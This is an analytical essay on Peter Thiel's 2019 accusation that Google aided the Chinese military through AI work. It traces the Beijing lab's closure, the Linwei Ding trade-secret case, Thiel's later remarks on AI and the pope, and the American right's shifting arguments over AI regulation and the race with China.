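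A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. It matters more when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Anyone can read the Chinese Communist Party's constitution and see whether it requires companies to share research with the army, so Thiel's shares in Facebook are irrelevant to that part of the op-ed. But he offered no evidence for the infiltration charge, and people who believed it had to rely on his reputation and industry contacts, as Trump did when he said that Thiel knew the subject better than anyone. A listener who knew that Thiel owned stakes in two of Google's rivals would have had good reason to wait for evidence.

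### What became of the Beijing laboratory

Google later closed the laboratory that had caused much of the controversy. In a note added to Fei-Fei Li's announcement of the laboratory, Google wrote that it closed two years after the 2017 launch, which suggests late 2019, but gave no month or reason. It also wrote, "We do not conduct AI research in China." Li, who had led the laboratory, had left the company in September 2018. Pressure from Thiel, Hawley and the Pentagon may have contributed to the closure, as may the trade war or Li's departure, but no public evidence settles the question.

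The closure also does not show what Google's researchers had done in China before it. The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, searched Chinese-language sources to find out, and NTD published its article as *Google's China Ties in AI Research Eyed* (2019). The newspaper acknowledged that it had no information suggesting that the Beijing laboratory had done sensitive research, but it found two other connections.

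Zhai Shumin, a Google scientist, wrote a paper with researchers at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences on how people select moving targets on a screen. The team developed an aid that made people about 57 percent faster at this task. In June 2019 the academy announced the results and listed the military among the fields that could use them. Two unnamed Chinese researchers told the South China Morning Post that the technique could help fighter pilots select fast-moving targets on a touch screen. After the newspaper asked Google for comment, the word "military" disappeared from the academy's announcement. Google replied that the paper dealt with a general question about touch screens and was "simply not about military applications".

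The other connection was with Tsinghua University in Beijing, where Google set up a joint AI research body in June 2018. Earlier that month a Chinese state newspaper had reported that the university was receiving more than 100 million yuan, about $14.5 million, from a commission of the Chinese armed forces for a military AI project.

These connections are the best public support for Thiel's concern, but they are modest. The touch-screen paper is clearly dual-use research, because the same method could help a pilot or someone playing a game on a phone. Google may have been sincere in saying that its scientist was thinking of phones. Tsinghua's military funding is a better reason for worry, because a company can find out who else is funding its partner. Google should probably have chosen its partners more carefully, but neither case shows that its managers decided to help the Chinese army.

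### The case of Linwei Ding

Thiel's suspicion that China could get Google's technology "out the back door" looks more plausible in hindsight. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019, two months before the speech. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* described how he pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

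By April 2023 Ding had taken more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. The pages described the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train large models. While still working at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied for a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing power.

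Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, with one count of each for every category of secret. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 after deliberating for three hours. The US Department of Justice called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, and an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

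Judge Vince Chhabria was not convinced of that. Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state-controlled bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did months later. The prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with such bodies from the start and had continued the same crime in December 2023 by downloading the files to his own computer. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

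On 20 August the judge threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions but kept the seven for theft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

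The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that had funded Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

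The case supports the worry about theft. One engineer, using simple methods, copied some of Google's most valuable designs over about a year. Lonsdale, of Palantir, had told CNBC in 2019 that Google's open, "academic" culture made it an easy target, which now looks like a reasonable warning. The case was not unusual either. Bill Hannas, a China specialist at Georgetown University who used to work for the CIA, said in GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google’s trade secrets* that known cases of outright theft benefiting China "number in the hundreds".

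But the case counts against Thiel's suggestion that Google's managers let China have their technology because they expected to lose it anyway. Ding had to steal the chip designs because Google was keeping them secret. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, so the theft convictions imply that Google had taken such steps. The company also detected the theft, reported it and gave evidence at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The FBI did eventually investigate how Google's AI technology was reaching China, but it treated Google as the victim, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

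The link to the Chinese state is also weaker than the verdict first suggested. The judge ruled only that prosecutors had not shown what Ding intended when he copied the files, which does not prove that there was no link. If an appeal court restores the espionage convictions, there will be stronger grounds for thinking that someone inside Google meant to help the Chinese government, but the evidence would still concern one employee, who hid what he was doing from the managers Thiel had accused.

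## The speech and the right's later arguments over AI

In July 2019 Thiel cited the rivalry with China as his reason for wanting federal agents to question Google. He kept talking about AI and China for the next seven years, but by 2026 he was citing the rivalry as his reason for opposing new rules on AI. By then many speakers at NatCon, where he had accused Google, wanted the government to restrain the whole industry.

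### Thiel on AI after 2019

In the autumn of 2019 Thiel gave two talks in which he called AI communist. He contrasted it with cryptocurrency, which people already thought of as vaguely libertarian. In *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, a recording of his talk at a technology conference, he argued that AI was the opposite because it was centralised. With AI, he said, "the computer knows more about you, than you know about yourself". He added that "Communist China loves AI" and that Silicon Valley was far too fond of it.

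This went further than the op-ed, because if AI naturally helps whoever wants central control, keeping it from the Chinese army would not make it harmless in American hands. Thiel did not draw that conclusion. When his host, the writer George Gilder, asked about the antitrust cases against big technology companies, Thiel said he had to be careful because he sat on Facebook's board. He then suggested that the companies' best defence was the likely alternative, Chinese firms under Communist Party control that would be "even more centralized, and literally communist". This defence also covered Google, which he had attacked over China months earlier.

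Thiel was still ambivalent on 13 November, when he spoke at the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank. In *2019 Wriston Lecture*, Thiel (2019) argued that the United States could not beat China on size and should compete on quality, partly by protecting its intellectual property. He thought it still had a powerful advantage in two areas, finance and the internet. He said the country should probably support its banks and technology companies as national champions, but that nobody could now imagine the head of Google claiming that what was good for Google was good for America.

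Thiel repeated the charge against Google at a Nixon Foundation event in 2021. He wanted to "call companies like Google out" for working on AI with China and not with the American military, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Peter Thiel Blasts Silicon Valley's 'Useful Idiots' for Selling Out to China*. By Google's account, the Beijing laboratory had been closed for more than a year by then. Thiel was more even-handed this time. Fox News' *American 'woke companies' blamed for fueling China's rise* reported that he also blamed Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and even Facebook, saying "woke politics" kept them from seeing themselves as American.

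He sounded much less certain in August 2024, talking to the podcaster Joe Rogan. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a partial transcript, quotes him calling the race "pretty crazy" and saying that military competition would make AI more dangerous. Armies would put AI on drones because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator, he said, and he saw no "good endgame". But he also suggested that China might hold back because the Communist Party is fanatical about control. It had already pushed aside Jack Ma of Alibaba and other technology bosses whose companies mostly strengthened its power but might also have threatened it, and it might treat AI the same way. Perhaps China was "not even in the running", he said, though he called all of this speculative. When Rogan raised espionage, Thiel granted that China could get hold of American work, but wondered whether it could contain such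 a system once it had built one.

In 2019 Thiel had compared AI to fission to argue that the government should care who gets it. He also drew a new lesson from nuclear technology when he told Rogan that dual use had ruined civilian nuclear power. After India built a bomb in the 1970s with help from reactor technology that he believed was American, he said, governments could either keep reactors from most countries, which looked unfair, or create a world authority to police them. He said they instead regulated nuclear power until new plants cost too much to build. He expected something similar for AI, because the people who feared it were "winning the arguments". He said the RAND Corporation was promoting global control of computing power, which sounded to him "even worse" than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

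By December 2025 Thiel had reluctantly come round to supporting the building of AI. He told The Spectator, in *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), that a few big companies might keep most of the gains and that AI would probably replace labour more than complement it. But with no other source of growth, he said, Americans "would be out of our minds not to take it". His prediction about labour was a concession, since he had told the 2019 conference that people who feared automation were really afraid of globalisation.

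He also said in that interview that large language models could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a human. He said people had expected this of AI for 70 years, then forgot about it in the decade before it happened. His own op-ed fits that description, since it told readers to forget the "sci-fi fantasy" of AGI. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still argue about whether such systems amount to AGI, but Thiel's claim that the field was "not clearly any closer" now looks wrong. His other point, that armies would find uses for AI well short of AGI, did not depend on that claim.

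### The pope and the Chinese Communist Party

Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026 and called on world leaders to regulate AI. On 30 June, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel said the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", as Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* for CNN. He explained the remark in a podcast that September. "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope," he said, but Americans might, so the encyclical could slow only the American side. Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*, quoted him as adding that Leo was not a communist agent but was "at least acting as a useful idiot".

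With that addition, Thiel distinguished between helping China and meaning to help it, which he had not done in his speech about Google. The argument still has a weak point in its assumption that China will race ahead whatever Americans do, which he had given Rogan a good reason to doubt. If the Chinese Communist Party restrains AI to protect its own power, American rules would put the United States at less of a disadvantage in the race. Speaking to the National Catholic Reporter, Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Villanova University, objected to the remark's logic of war, in which "whoever is not working with us is working for the enemy".

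Thiel also has religious reasons for distrusting global regulation. He has argued that the Antichrist could be a world government that takes power by promising to protect people from AI or global warming, according to the CNN report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance's puppet master having a very normal one* (2026). In an essay with Sam Wolfe, he described the Antichrist as a technocrat who talks about safety and ethics. Fortune (2026) took the essay's theology seriously but noted that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Like his 2019 attack on Google, the theory serves his interests as an investor.

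### Whether the speech started the AI race argument

Some evidence from the time suggests that the speech mattered. Trump responded within two days, and that November the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor wrote in *Google's AI Work in China Stirs Questions of Allegiance and National Security* (2019) that Thiel had "sparked a debate" with his remarks. But the idea of an AI race was already two years old.

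*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Altman had reportedly applied the Manhattan Project comparison, Thiel's favourite, to China before Thiel used it against Google in 2019.

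By 2018, technology companies were also citing the race with China as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that year that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Thiel, who was on Facebook's board, made much the same argument when he defended big technology companies in the autumn of 2019.

Other people did more than Thiel to turn the idea into policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Transformer links those controls to officials who had worked at CSET or studied existential risk at Oxford. Some of them worried that whichever country built AGI first would gain a permanent advantage,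 the prospect Thiel had dismissed.

Several of Thiel's associates reached high office. Vance, now vice president, had worked at Thiel's investment firm Mithril and received $15 million from him for the 2022 Senate race. David Sacks, who ran AI policy in Trump's second White House, had been chief operating officer of PayPal. Kratsios returned to a senior technology post, though he was already in government when Thiel gave the speech. These careers show that Thiel had access, but his associates did not simply carry out what he had called for in 2019. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, which is hard to reconcile with Thiel calling work with China "seemingly treasonous".

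The speech was early for the nationalist right, but the race argument would very probably have spread without it. Dunford, Hawley and Trump had already complained that Google helped China and not America. Thiel worded the complaint more memorably and added a theory about spies, which did not catch on.

By 2026 politicians and technology executives treated the rivalry with China as common ground. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) covers that March's Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of lawmakers and technology executives where Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, gave a keynote. Opponents of regulation were already accusing people of helping Beijing before Thiel attacked the pope. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of a policy group funded by Meta said that politicians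 like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Transformer doubts that China is in the race Americans imagine. The country's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and its economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Kania made a similar point about general-purpose technology in 2019. Thiel's op-ed holds up better on this point than many later warnings because he told readers to look at ordinary applications, though he thought first of the military ones.

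### NatCon turns on the AI companies

The fifth NatCon in Washington, held from 2 to 4 September 2025, was largely hostile to the AI industry. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) said that earlier conferences had discussed technology in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, and that the age of AI had "seemingly" come "overnight". But Thiel had given a keynote about AI as a weapon at the first conference. Since a sympathetic conservative outlet could overlook the speech, it probably had little influence on how the movement thought about AI.

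The discussion had moved a long way by 2025. Senator Josh Hawley, who had pressed Google about China in 2019, now attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. He argued that its followers wanted to replace what is common in human life, "which means replacing common people", as Adams (2025) reported in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*. A release from his office, *ICYMI* (2025), summed up the speech as a warning that "AI Threatens the Working Man". Rachel Bovard, who helped to organise the conference, had opened it by saying that conservatism "is about human dignity", according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. On this view, an AI company can do great harm without any connection to China.

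Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went furthest, calling for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as "traitors to our nation" and "threats to our kids". Hours later he confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, and told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism. Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, had accused Google of something like treason at the conference six years earlier, and Miller, also a speaker there, extended the accusation to the whole AI industry.

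Miller and others could draw on the speech's argument about loyalty. Thiel had asked whether a powerful company served the country, and wanted the state to find out. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* quotes a critic who doubted that people in Silicon Valley were "even that dedicated to the United States of America", because some of them talked about being a network rather than a country. Thiel had said much the same about technology companies in 2021, although he had once paid for research into new communities at sea. But he had offered little to anyone worried about family life or human dignity, and in 2019 he had dismissed the fear of automation.

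People who want to build AI fast could cite Thiel's remarks about weapons and China in support. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed at "global dominance" and called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in the armed forces. Thiel's complaint that Google would not help the Pentagon fits that programme well. But he also wanted federal agents to question a leading American AI company about its work, which sits badly with people who mostly want the government to stop obstructing the industry.

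The September 2025 meeting appears to be the most recent NatCon, but the dispute continued elsewhere. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told Blaze Media in *Silicon Rebellion* (2026) that the right's quarrels over well-known media personalities were "all noise" compared with the fight he expected over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* reported that an opponent of the big AI companies dominated a debate in Dallas in September 2026, and described the language of Trump's populist supporters as suited to the campaign against those companies. Trump himself had recently posted that people who opposed data centres wanted to be "backwards and poor".

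### Google, chips and copied models

Meanwhile, Google had done much of what Thiel wanted. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for cloud-computing work worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise it had made after Project Maven not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder whose "Manhattan Project" remark had opened Thiel's op-ed, co-wrote the announcement. It said democracies should lead in AI and companies should help governments support national security. That July the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it began offering Google's Gemini model to its staff.

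There is no good evidence that Thiel's attack caused this. Google's rivals were making the same shift, and military contracts had become more valuable. Still, Google no longer fits his 2019 description of it as a company that would work in China but not with the Pentagon.

American officials were also no longer worried mainly about research laboratories in China. The Biden administration tried to slow Chinese AI by restricting its access to chips. A government can block shipments of a physical product that few companies know how to make, but it has little power over published papers or researchers who change jobs.

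The newer worry is that Chinese companies copy finished American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese companies in September 2026. A developer in China can do this by sending a great many questions to an American model over the internet, without a partner at Google or a spy in its offices. Thiel had imagined managers sending technology "out the front door". Distillation also uses access that the American companies provide, but they are trying to stop the practice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competitors, although distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself.
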